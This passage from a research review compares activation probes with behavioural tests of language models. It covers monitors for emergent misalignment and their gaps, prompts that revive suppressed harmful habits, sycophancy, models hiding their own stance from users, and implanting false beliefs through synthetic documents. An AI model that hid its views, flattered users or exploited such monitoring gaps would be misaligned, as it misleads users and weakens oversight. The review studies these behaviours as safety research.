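| All seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One direction for an "evil" persona | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| The main axis of movement among the seven | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total distance the activations had moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits mattered. Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. As in the spillover study, most of the movement was along one shared axis, which accounted for 78.6% of the variation between runs. Training on harmless mathematics and training on bad medical advice moved Llama and Gemma in almost the same direction along these traits, but by different distances.

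To check that the monitor was not just detecting large changes, Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on safe answers to the same questions. In Llama, the safe training moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous training did. The monitor still raised false alarms on only 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones, so it was detecting something about the content of the training answers.

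But the monitor gave almost no advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged the behaviour before it crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The median lead was zero steps and the mean was 0.4. On the financial advice data, Llama had the longest average lead of any model, at ten steps, or one checkpoint. The researchers therefore recommend the monitor as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioural test, not as a warning of future changes.

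The method also cannot work without behavioural tests, because it is fitted to checkpoints that researchers have already judged. When researchers applied it to training that updated all of a model's parameters instead of a small added set, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, it missed all of them until researchers refitted it with data from that model, after which it missed 16%. It also failed on models that were misaligned before the training began.

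These trait directions outperformed other summaries of the activations. None of the competing monitors used the model's answers, so the results don't show whether the directions would also outperform a small behavioural test. Collecting one or two answers to each of 20 questions at every checkpoint, for example, might have taken little more compute than the 115 prompts.

### Prompts that revive a suppressed habit

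Training can leave a habit that appears only under certain prompts. In inoculation prompting, a developer adds to the training examples an instruction that openly asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The model tends to learn to associate the behaviour with the instruction and to behave normally without it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) looked for a way to predict which other prompts would bring the behaviour back.

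Researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on harmful advice, with an instruction to be malicious. The smaller model gave harmful answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction restored. In a second set of models, the suppressed behaviour was writing in capital letters. The researchers tested 18 prompts for harmful advice and 20 for capitals.

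For each prompt, they recorded the model's activation just before it answered and calculated its cosine similarity with the average activation over the training examples. They compared this with the similarity between the prompt's text and the training instruction, which they measured with a separate text encoder. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with how often the prompts revived the habit.

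| Habit and model size | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice, 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Harmful advice, 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The correlations for capital letters were probably negative because some of the prompts mentioned capitals only to forbid them. A text encoder can rate such a prompt as similar to an instruction to use capitals, since both are about the same subject. A person, or a language model asked to guess the effect of each prompt, would not make that mistake, so text similarity was a weak baseline, especially for this habit.

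The activation results may also be inflated, because Kwon and colleagues picked the layer with the highest correlation for each habit and model. They describe the prompts used to pick the layer as held out, but list only one set of prompts for each habit. With 18 or 20 prompts and dozens of layers, the best layer can look strong partly by chance.

The comparison did not include a behavioural predictor. The activations were read from the model after training, so the researchers could also have sampled a few of its answers, and the first words of an answer show whether it is in capitals. They also measured how often the original 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers under some of the same prompts. They could have used that rate to forecast behaviour before training, but did not. The study shows that the trained model represents effective triggers much as it represented the training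 examples, but it does not show that activations identify those triggers better than a quick test would.

### Forecasts from before training

A limited search found no study that scored both behavioural and activation-based forecasts on the same training runs, with both measurements taken before training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) come closest in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on narrow harmful datasets, such as risky financial advice and insecure computer code. Language models then scored the answers to each test question for harmlessness from 0 to 100.

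To test whether the scores could be predicted, the researchers recorded the model's activation for each question before the fine-tuning. They measured the size of each activation along 150 random directions and used these measurements in a regression to predict the scores after fine-tuning. Each question set contained either 1,414 everyday questions or 320 questions about harmful subjects. On held-out questions, the regression explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores. Shuffling the scores reduced this to about zero.

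They also compared the scores with those of the original pretrained model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. The average correlation across partly overlapping sets of training runs was about 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation.

The activations appear to predict much better than the behavioural measure, in a comparison that favours them. The regression could weight 150 numbers to fit the results, while the behavioural measure was one raw score. The regression was also fitted to the trained model's scores on other questions, so nobody could have made these predictions until the model had been trained and tested on those questions, even though the activations came from before training. A regression fitted to one training run might help to forecast another, but the study does not test this, and different training datasets led to misaligned answers on different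 questions.

There was also no baseline that used only the question text. Almost any misaligned model may give a harmful answer to a question about revenge or quick money, and a regression could learn this from the question's subject alone. Predicting the size of a score is also easier than predicting whether a model will change sides, which is what matters for a stance.

Even so, the study suggests that activations might have an advantage when a model's scores barely vary between questions. On one set of 24 questions, the instruction-tuned model scored at least 97 out of 100 on every question before the harmful training, and between about 74 and nearly 100 afterwards. When the initial scores are almost identical, they provide little basis for predicting which answers will change, but the model's activations still differ from question to question. The same could happen with a model trained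 to decline every political question.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses a format that could allow a fair comparison between behavioural and internal evidence. A forecaster receives a description of the training data, some sample questions and the model's rate of misaligned answers before training, then estimates the chance that the rate will pass a set threshold. Researchers could give one forecaster more samples of the model's behaviour and another its activations, then score both on the same training runs.

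The spillover study's training runs could also provide such a test. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues' method forecasts side effects from the similarity between a model's representations of different values, and it would apply equally well to the 24 traits. It would have to beat the system prompt's 0.58, and it would have to outperform drift to show that its forecasts captured something about particular traits.

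## When wording or an answer threshold changes the answer

A probe and a model's answers can disagree because of the last processing steps before the model outputs a word. The model may be so biased towards "yes" that the question hardly affects its answer, or the question's grammar may reverse its answer. Researchers can often tell which has happened from the answer probabilities, without a probe.

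### One answer to every question

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not" or two swapped nouns. The model answered "YES" every time, so its answers were perfectly consistent and exactly half were right, but they gave no information about which conclusions were valid.

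A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, even for types of argument missing from its training data. The difference can also be detected without a probe, using the model's margin, which is the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO". Valid conclusions tended to have higher margins than invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.887. Measuring the margin takes no training, only access to the answer probabilities.

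The model answers "YES" whenever the margin is above zero, which it was for all 1,200 conclusions, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations. If a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.3 and an invalid one has 2.5, the model ranks them correctly but answers "YES" to both. Moving the threshold to about 2.9 raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers chose the threshold using 29 types of argument and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for each type.

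The model ranked the conclusions well enough to show, without a probe, that it had information about which were valid. The probe did somewhat better, with 90% accuracy, but its advantage in AUC shrank from 0.076 in this model to about 0.01 in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The probe also partly detected plausibility rather than logic, since a probe given the conclusions without the premises scored 0.817.

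Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect as moving the threshold. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 82%, while the model's ranking of the conclusions stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.79). Across 90 combinations of model and prompt format, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (ρ = −0.93), but the quality of the ranking varied much less. A new prompt can change many of a model's answers while leaving its relative preferences mostly intact. Such changes are hard to predict because a threshold fitted to one phrasing often worked poorly for another.

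Questions about a model's stance have no correct answers that could be used to fit a threshold. Villuri and colleagues also tried setting the threshold at the median margin, which needs no labels and again gave 81%, but this relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid. Nobody knows what share of a list of policies a model should support, and a threshold at the median would classify any model as agreeing with half of them.

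Reversing the statement gives a better correction. Suppose the margin for a statement is v + k, where v is the model's leaning and k is its general preference for "yes". The margin for the reversed statement is then −v + k. If the two margins are 5 and 3, half their difference gives v = 1 and half their sum gives k = 4. The model answers "yes" to both, but it leans slightly towards the first. This works only if the model interprets the reversal correctly and k is the same for both statements.

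### Separating sensitivity from the criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human judgement, has names for the two things that went separately right and wrong in Qwen3-0.6B. Sensitivity is how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, and the criterion is how much evidence they need before saying "yes". If H is the share of "yes" answers when "yes" is right, F is the share when "yes" is wrong, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

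d′ = z(H) − z(F), and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where d′ is sensitivity and c is the criterion. A model with H = 84% and F = 50% has a d′ of 1 and a c of −0.5, so it says "yes" readily. A model with H = 50% and F = 16% also has a d′ of 1, but its c is +0.5. Both are right 67% of the time.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, used this approach to study when models consider an action worth taking. They wrote 1,880 questions about using a tool, such as whether it is wise to run a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously damp one. A simple rule scored each action from −3 to 3 by how much closer it would bring the situation to normal. They then fitted each model's answers with

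P(yes) = σ(a(U − τ)),

where σ is the logistic function, U is the score, the slope a measures sensitivity, and τ is the score at which the model becomes more likely than not to say "yes". Of the 21 models for which they could estimate τ well, 18 had a positive τ, so they said "yes" less often than the rule warranted.

These models might be cautious about acting, or they might just prefer the word "No". To find out, the researchers also asked reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "No" means the action is a good idea. A preference for "No" makes a model look cautious on the original question and eager on the reversed one. The researchers therefore wrote the thresholds for the original and reversed questions as τ_d + b and τ_d − b, where τ_d is caution about the action and b is the preference for "No". The table shows two models that look almost the same on the original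 question.

| Model | Threshold, original question | Threshold, reversed questions | Caution (τ_d) | Preference for "No" (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | +2.50 | +3.10 | +2.80 | −0.30 |
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −4.28 | −0.86 | +3.42 |

Gemma's caution is real, while GLM's apparent caution is mostly a tendency to answer "No". Values beyond 3 in either direction are unreliable because no question had such a score, but their signs are clear. Of the 16 models tested, three Qwen3.5 models behaved like GLM, and the other 12, including Gemma, stayed cautious after the correction. Ordinary paraphrases could not have revealed this difference. Under each of five rewordings that kept the meaning of "yes", 15 or all 16 models looked cautious.

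This analysis uses only the models' printed answers, but the reversed questions have to be clear. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) advises against wordings such as "don't you agree?", because a "yes" can mean either agreement or disagreement.

Sensitivity carried over to other tests better than the criterion did. Models with high sensitivity on the tool questions also tended to have high sensitivity on three of four other tests of when to act, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.70. For the criterion, three of the four correlations were not significant, and the fourth depended on three models. So how readily a model says "yes" in one format is a poor guide to how readily it will in another.

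The answer threshold can also influence a probe. Dong and colleagues trained probes on models' own "Yes" and "No" answers and steered the models with the resulting directions. In Mistral-Small-24B, steering raised the share of cases in which the model called a tool from 37% to 55% and lowered accuracy by three points, as one might expect if it changed the model's readiness to act. However, only four of 16 models passed all the controls. When the probe was retrained on answers to a reversed question, the new direction was almost unrelated to the old one in three of the four models checked, with cosines between −0.03 and 0.06. A probe trained on forced choices in a single wording may therefore learn something specific to that wording, so its training data should include reversed questions.

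Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, does not isolate the criterion either. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found that it changed both sensitivity and the criterion across 168,000 trials.

### Rankings that run backwards

A badly placed threshold does not change how a model ranks the questions, so it cannot explain a reversed ranking. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found reversed rankings when asking models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated human and AI newspaper texts well, with a median d′ of 2.66. But Qwen3-8B's own answers had a d′ of −1.01, because the model gave human texts higher scores for "AI" than it gave AI texts. This reversal was mostly not visible in the printed answers, because in 23 of 36 conditions a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

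Reversing the model's scores would help here, but a researcher has to know when to do it. In some models, a probe trained on newspaper texts had the same problem when Laubrock applied it to chat messages. It separated human from AI writing, but its scores were reversed. Word counts alone separated the texts at least as well as the probes did, so the probes' success did not depend on anything hidden in the activations.

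Villuri and colleagues reversed a model's ranking of valid and invalid conclusions by changing the answer labels. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one of the two option orders. The model distinguished valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but attached the wrong letters to them. Contested questions have no correct answers to expose this mistake, so a survey that uses arbitrary letters should repeat some questions with "yes" and "no".

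### Grammatical rewrites of political statements

The studies above concern facts and practical judgements. Huang, Padó and Weeber's study of political answers used six rewrites. Two were the negations and opposites from Ceron and colleagues' dataset. The other four keep the meaning:

- **Voice:** changing an active sentence to passive, or the reverse.
- **It-cleft:** "It is the vaccination certificate that organisers should be able to request."
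- **Wh-cleft:** "What organisers should be able to request is a vaccination certificate."
- **Support verb:** replacing "request" with "make a request for".

When both answers in a pair were clear, they contradicted each other between 0% and 27% of the time, depending on the model and the rewrite. Reversals caused the most contradictions and support verbs the fewest. Combining rewrites usually caused more contradictions. When a statement contained both a negation and a wh-cleft, Qwen3-4B contradicted its original answer 48% of the time, about as often as if it had chosen sides at random.

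To measure smaller changes, Huang and colleagues used their split of the ratings' variance into statement, wording and chance. They call the part due to wording articulation sensitivity (AS):

AS = the average over all statements of (r − r′)²/2,

where r is the average rating of the original and r′ that of the rewrite. Doubling any of the three variances and taking the square root gives a typical difference in points on the seven-point scale. If every rating fell from 6 to 5 after a rewrite, for example, AS would be 0.5, and √(2 × 0.5) = 1 point. A few large changes can produce the same figure as many small ones.

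The table shows these typical differences for the four rewrites that keep the meaning, and the flip rates for all six.

| Model | Between two wordings | Between two statements | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.63–1.23 points | 2.11–2.31 points | 3.5–27.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.53–0.92 points | 1.61–1.75 points | 0–19.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.58–0.89 points | 1.28–1.41 points | 0–23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.28–0.60 points | 0.99–1.03 points | 0–14.3% |

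Repeated ratings of one prompt typically differed by 0.2 to 0.6 points, so chance does not explain most of the effect of wording. Rewording changed the larger models' ratings less, but partly because they gave more neutral ratings to everything. In the smaller Gemma model, the difference between wordings for it-clefts was 58% as large as the difference between statements, and in the larger one it was 57%. For changes of voice, it fell from 52% to 37%.

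The published AS formula is less useful for negations and opposites because it compares the ratings directly. A model that correctly changed its rating from 6 to 2 would seem highly sensitive to wording. The flip rate avoids this problem because it accounts for the expected reversal.

### Where the original answer can be restored

In their patching experiment, Huang and colleagues measured how far apart two sets of rating probabilities were with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points that probability would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. Their restoration score was

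R = 1 − (distance from the original after patching)/(distance before patching).

If the model gives the original a rating of 6 and the rewrite a 3, the distance is 3. A patch that raises the rewrite's rating to 5 reduces the distance to 1, so R is 0.67.

Patching the prompt's final token restored the original answer best in middle-to-late layers. Some success in late layers is guaranteed, because the model computes its rating from that token's vector after the last layer, so copying the vector at that point restores the rating completely. The layer at which restoration begins is more informative.

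The researchers patched only the final token, because a statement and its rewrite can differ in length and their other tokens may not line up. The stance could therefore have changed earlier, at the statement's own tokens. Patching the final token in an early layer would not reveal such a change, because attention in later layers would bring the rewritten statement's information back in.

The patching also reveals little about how grammar affects the larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B. Rewrites that kept the meaning rarely flipped these models' answers, so the researchers patched only negations and opposites, using pairs in which the model had correctly reversed its answer. The results therefore show where in these models a correct response to a change of meaning arises, not where wording causes a mistake.

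Laubrock copied activations between the base and finished versions of a model while both read the same prompt, which made it possible to patch more positions. Several base models judged negated statements badly, although probes could distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and later training corrected the models' answers. By the middle layers, the correction was in the tokens after the statement. In earlier layers, the statement's own tokens also contributed, strongly in one of the four models, so a change that appears at the end of a prompt can begin in earlier tokens.

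### Testing whether a probe's score reverses

Researchers can also apply a consistency test to activations by negating a statement and checking whether a probe's score reverses. The truth probes in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments failed this test. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the fault can lie in the model rather than the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on positive statements about a topic and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six in the much stronger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Any AUC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a lenient standard.

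Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, turned the test into a score. They paired harmful statements with safe ones, such as "Men should not show vulnerability" and "Men can show vulnerability and be respected", and added "Yes" or "No" after each. A probe trained without labels then gave each of the four texts a score from 0 to 1. Their contradiction index is

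CI = p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No).

If the two "Yes" scores are 0.85 and 0.88 and the "No" scores are 0.15 and 0.12, the index is 0.77, because the probe scores "Yes" much higher than "No" for both statements. If the "Yes" scores are 0.92 and 0.14 and the "No" scores are 0.08 and 0.86, the index is 0.20. If every score is 0.5, the index is 0.50.

A second measure, polar consistency, checks whether accepting one statement matches rejecting the other:

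PC = ±½{[p(safe, Yes) − p(harmful, No)]² + [p(safe, No) − p(harmful, Yes)]²}.

The sign is negative if the "Yes" scores favour one statement and the "No" scores favour the other. Good probes score close to zero, but so does a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. Sadiekh and colleagues therefore warn against using either measure alone and also report how accurately the probe separates safe from harmful statements.

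The experiment covered 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the probe reached 75% accuracy in only 28% of layers. The median contradiction index associated with that accuracy was 0.41, closer to the 0.50 of an uninformative probe than to the 0.20 of the clear example. Replacing "not" with the meaningless "ttt" changed the index by 0.32 on average in the larger models, which suggests that the scores depended on the negation. However, a probe for what is socially acceptable and a probe for what the model itself favours would both pass the same test.

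*Social Priors* (2026) comes closer to testing a model's own position. It examines fine-tuned models that each treat one set of claims as true and three rival sets as false. On a truth probe fitted to the original Qwen3-32B, negation should therefore lower the scores of a model's own claims and raise those of the rival claims. It did so for all 12 targets that allowed the test.

For a policy such as rent caps, the same test could help locate a failure. Suppose a model agrees both that rents should be capped and that they should not be. If the probe's score reverses between the two statements, the model has processed the "not", and the problem probably arises between the activations and the answer. If the score does not reverse, the model may have missed the negation, or the probe may be measuring the statement's topic rather than the model's stance.

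## When the inside and the output hold different positions

A misplaced threshold or a missed "not" can explain some conflicts between a model's activations and its answers. But a probe and a model's replies can also indicate different positions when the model has understood the question and answered it fluently. Pradhan and colleagues' study of advice provides the clearest example.

They used 220 contested questions: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI. They tested three closed models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5) and three open-weight ones (Ministral 14B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8-27B). A forced choice established each model's own side on each question. In fresh conversations, the researchers then asked about the same question in three other ways, which they call framings:

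- **Advocacy:** the user asks for the strongest argument for a stated view.
- **Hypothetical:** the user has been asked the question, leans towards one view and wants help thinking it through.
- **Advice:** the user leans towards one view and has to make the decision personally.

### Own influence and ask influence

Two language models scored each reply from −4 to +4 according to which side it supported. The researchers then set the signs so that a positive score always meant support for the model's own side. Each question gave a pair of scores: s₁ when the user asked for or leaned towards the model's side, and s₂ when the user asked for or leaned towards the other side. From these they calculated

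own influence = ½(s₁ + s₂), and ask influence = ½(s₁ − s₂).

Suppose a model chooses rent caps when forced to pick. Its reply to a user who favours caps scores +3, and its reply to a user who opposes them scores −1. This gives an own influence of ½(3 − 1) = 1 and an ask influence of ½(3 + 1) = 2. The model mostly follows the user, but its replies lean towards caps on average. A model that followed every user completely would have an own influence of 0 and an ask influence of 4, while one that always argued for its own side would have an own influence of 4 and an ask influence of 0.

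In advocacy, all six models argued for either side almost equally well, with an average ask influence of 3.87 and an own influence near zero. They differed much more in the hypothetical framing. The table shows their results on public policy; the last two columns can be derived from the first two.

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Average score when the user shares the model's side | Average score when the user opposes it |
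|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | +2.93 | +0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | +0.98 | −0.36 |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | +3.34 | −2.74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | +3.09 | −2.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | +2.94 | −2.56 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | +0.68 | −0.60 |

Pradhan and colleagues describe Grok as overriding the user, and on some questions it did. All its replies about cancelling student debt began with "No", whichever way the user leaned. But its average reply to users who disagreed with it was close to neutral, so it must have given way on other questions. The models pushed their own side hardest on moral questions and stayed most neutral on policy. In the advice framing, ask influence fell by about half a point on average, while own influence stayed about the same.

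When a hypothetical reply argued against the user's position, it left out the model's own view 85% of the time, so users usually could not tell that the model favoured a side. Sonnet stated its view in 42% of such replies and Qwen in 8%. The pattern was reversed in Betley and colleagues' experiments on estimates, where Qwen models explained how their values had biased the answer and Claude models claimed to be unbiased. How open a model is in one task therefore does not reliably predict how open it is in another.

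### A probe for the model's own side

Ministral followed users' political leanings closely, so its replies seemed to contain little of its own position. Yet Pradhan and colleagues' probe, trained on the model's forced choices, predicted which side the model took on policy questions left out of the training. As reported earlier, the probe's accuracy was 0.88, against a baseline of 0.53.

However, a researcher who averaged enough of Ministral's replies could have detected some of the same leaning without a probe. Ministral's own influence on policy was small, but its 95% interval, 0.14 to 0.45, excluded zero. Its replies supported users who shared its side with an average strength of 3.34, compared with 2.74 for users who opposed it.

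A probe trained on one framing also worked on the others, and the directions were similar across framings. Probes also transferred between subjects, for example from the other four domains to software, although the directions differed. This makes it unlikely that the probes only recognised left-wing or right-wing wording. They could still have detected which option most people prefer, since models often choose the popular side. Pradhan and colleagues warn that their probe might partly track a general direction for the assistant's persona.

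### What steering changed

To test whether the direction affects replies, the researchers shifted the activations away from the model's own side at two layers, throughout the prompt and the reply. The average for Qwen's hypothetical replies moved from +1.29 to −1.76. Ministral's also changed sides, but those of Muse, whose probe was the least accurate, barely moved. Shifts of the same size in random directions had little effect.

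The full dose was 3, which is large. One unit equals the average distance between activations when the model agrees with the user and when it disagrees, so a dose of 1 would be enough to make a typical disagreement look like a typical agreement. At the full dose, about half of Ministral's replies were garbled, and the researchers excluded them. A dose of 1.5 gives better evidence because it left 96% of the replies usable and still moved them in the same direction.

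Removing the direction did not change the replies. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that the model stores the same information in several places. Alternatively, the model may not normally rely on this direction, even though a strong push along it can change the reply. Gilg and colleagues found a similar combination of results for their preference direction in Gemma.

In advocacy, steering made almost no difference to Ministral or Muse. The researchers conclude that in every framing, models compute whether they agree with the stated view, but that training gives them an "output policy" that determines how much this judgement affects the reply. On this account, the judgement has no influence in advocacy and some in the other two framings.

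The advocacy test supports this account less than it seems to. The researchers steered the models only on requests to argue against their own side, and only towards agreeing with those requests. The models were already arguing the requested side at nearly full strength, so steering them towards agreement could hardly strengthen the argument. Steering towards disagreement would have been a better test, because if the models still argued at full strength, their judgement would probably have no influence on advocacy.

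Qwen's result is also less clear than the others. Its own influence in advocacy rose from 0.03 to 0.50 under steering. The researchers steered only one reply in each pair, so that reply probably moved by about 0.9 points. It moved towards Qwen's own side, although the push should have made Qwen more willing to argue against that side. Such a strong push may have made the arguments worse.

### Behaviour supplied the probe's labels

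Ministral picks one side when asked to choose and supports the other when a user leans that way. The researchers knew the model's own side only from its forced choices, and they trained the probe to match them. The conflict is therefore between two kinds of behaviour as much as between the model's activations and its replies.

Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that they use "position" to mean a model's forced-choice behaviour, not a belief. The probe also shows that information about that choice is present while the model processes a prompt that does not ask for it. If Ministral formed a view only when forced to choose, the probe should have failed on the hypothetical prompts.

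The result would be less useful for forecasting. To predict which side Ministral would take if its developer trained it to be less agreeable, a researcher could ask it to choose a side, without using activations. The probe could improve on this forced choice only where the two disagree, which happened on about 12% of policy prompts. Pradhan and colleagues count these cases as errors. The forced choice might have been misleading in some of them, but the study offers no way to find out.

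### Conflict avoidance inside, flattery outside

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, report a case in which Gemma-2-9B's activations and output seem to show different kinds of sycophancy. They gave the model 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a manager asking an employee to approve misleading results. Three system prompts told the model to play a warm person who wants harmony, a charming person who seeks approval, or an anxious person who avoids conflict. A fourth, neutral prompt described someone balanced and honest.

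The researchers then checked which sycophantic condition most resembled the neutral one. In the layer 18 activations, it was conflict avoidance 84.7% of the time and approval-seeking 6.8%. In the text of the replies, measured by a separate text encoder, it was approval-seeking 54.2% of the time and conflict avoidance 20.8%. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model is conflict-avoidant internally but expresses this in an approval-seeking style.

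The percentages make the mismatch look larger than it is, because they show only which of the three conditions was nearest, and one had to be nearest. The neutral replies had an average cosine similarity of 0.648 with the approval-seeking replies, 0.627 with the warm ones and 0.609 with the conflict-avoidant ones, so a small change in style could alter the order. The neutral replies were also much less sycophantic, scoring 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.87 to 0.94 for the others.

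The activations may also have a simpler explanation. If the conflict-avoidance prompt changed the activations less than the other two prompts did, its activations would be closest to the neutral ones even if the neutral model were not avoiding conflict. The neutral prompt was also an instruction to play a character, so the result may not describe the model's default behaviour.

The causal evidence is weakest for conflict avoidance, the kind of sycophancy that supposedly produces the neutral replies. When the researchers added eight directions for approval-seeking to a neutral run, they recovered 98% of the corresponding change in the model's output. The figure for conflict avoidance was 40%, and it varied greatly between situations. They did not test whether steering could turn one kind of sycophancy into another. A more direct test of their explanation would be to push the neutral activations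 away from conflict avoidance and check whether the replies change.

### Measuring both on the same scale

A comparison between a probe's reading and a model's answer is easier to interpret when both come from the same moment and use the same scale. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) tested Gemma 4 12B this way, using a story about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. The model rated the doctor's possible motives from 1 to 6 while playing hundreds of survey respondents. At the last token before each rating, the researchers recorded both the rating probabilities and the probe's reading.

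They converted both to a scale on which 1 matches short texts that state the motive outright and 0 matches texts that state an opposite motive. The table shows the results when the doctor reports the fraud to the clinic's compliance office.

| Motive | Probe | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm the colleague | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |

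The model rated the two bad motives lower than people did. The probe's readings were about as low as these ratings, so they gave no sign that training had taught the model to hide its suspicions. For the good motives, the model's ratings were well above the probe's readings. Wu and Shi conclude that the model exaggerates good motives somewhat when it reports its judgement.

That conclusion depends on the probe detecting what the model represents, and in one check it may have failed to. Adding a sentence about the doctor's rivalry with the colleague raised the self-interest rating by 0.50 but the probe's reading by only 0.03, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.32. The model evidently used the information, so it probably represented it in some form that the probe missed. The probe could have missed concern for others in the same way. Wu and Shi point out that a reading near zero shows only that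 there is little signal along the direction they tested.

Steering also affected the motive ratings differently. Pushing the activations along the direction for intent to harm gradually raised the rating for that motive to the human level. The duty rating hardly moved until the push reached 80% of the distance between the two sets of example texts, and then it fell sharply. This fits the idea that something besides the probed direction supports the duty rating. But each push also changed the ratings of other motives, so the test does not show where the extra virtue comes from.

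### Playing a character and adopting its beliefs

The opposite problem arises when a model's answers suggest a belief that it may not hold. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models historical characters, such as Darwin, who accepted some claims now known to be false. They measured how far each method of giving a model a character moved these claims on a truth probe, where 0 was typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. They also presented the claims as the model's own statements, challenged them, and asked questions whose answers depended on them.

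The table shows their results for Llama-3.3-70B. For comparison, they included a model with emergent misalignment.

| Training | Shift towards "true" on the probe | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model that had learned to imitate a character sounded convincing but usually abandoned the character's claims when challenged. The behavioural tests and the probe both indicate that the change was shallow. The two measures differ more on the other two models, which behaved similarly although the probe reading moved more than twice as far in one as in the other. The comparison is not exact, because the emergent misalignment tests used different claims, and the probe figure comes from statements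 that denied or praised historical atrocities, while the behavioural figures cover a wider set.

### Implanted facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models believe false facts, so they knew which beliefs to look for. Their most successful method was to write tens of thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated a false fact as true, and then fine-tune a model on them. One set described professional bakers who bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

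They implanted 24 facts in Llama-3.3-70B and tested whether it used them in other tasks. The model trained on the baking documents might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, with a prompt that didn't mention the false fact. The researchers also told models that they had just learned something false, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. The models kept most of the implanted facts, except for some of the most absurd.

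A standard truth probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, mostly matched the models' behaviour. It usually classified the implanted fact as true and the fact it replaced as false. But it gave similar results when the researchers had only stated the false fact in a persuasive system prompt. Models often abandoned those prompted facts under pressure, a weakness that showed up in their behaviour but not in the probe's results.

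This seems to conflict with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that prompts barely change a model's representation of truth, especially as both studies used the same model. But Slocum and colleagues chose the most convincing of 20 prompts written to make the model accept a fact, while Sturgeon and colleagues asked the model to play a character. The studies also applied their probes to different kinds of text, so they do not show which difference explains the different results.

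### Probes trained to find the false facts

Slocum and colleagues then tried a harder test, which they call adversarial probing. A standard probe tests whether an implanted fact looks more like a true statement than a false one. An adversarial probe is trained to find any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama-3.1-8B and added 20 real facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact.

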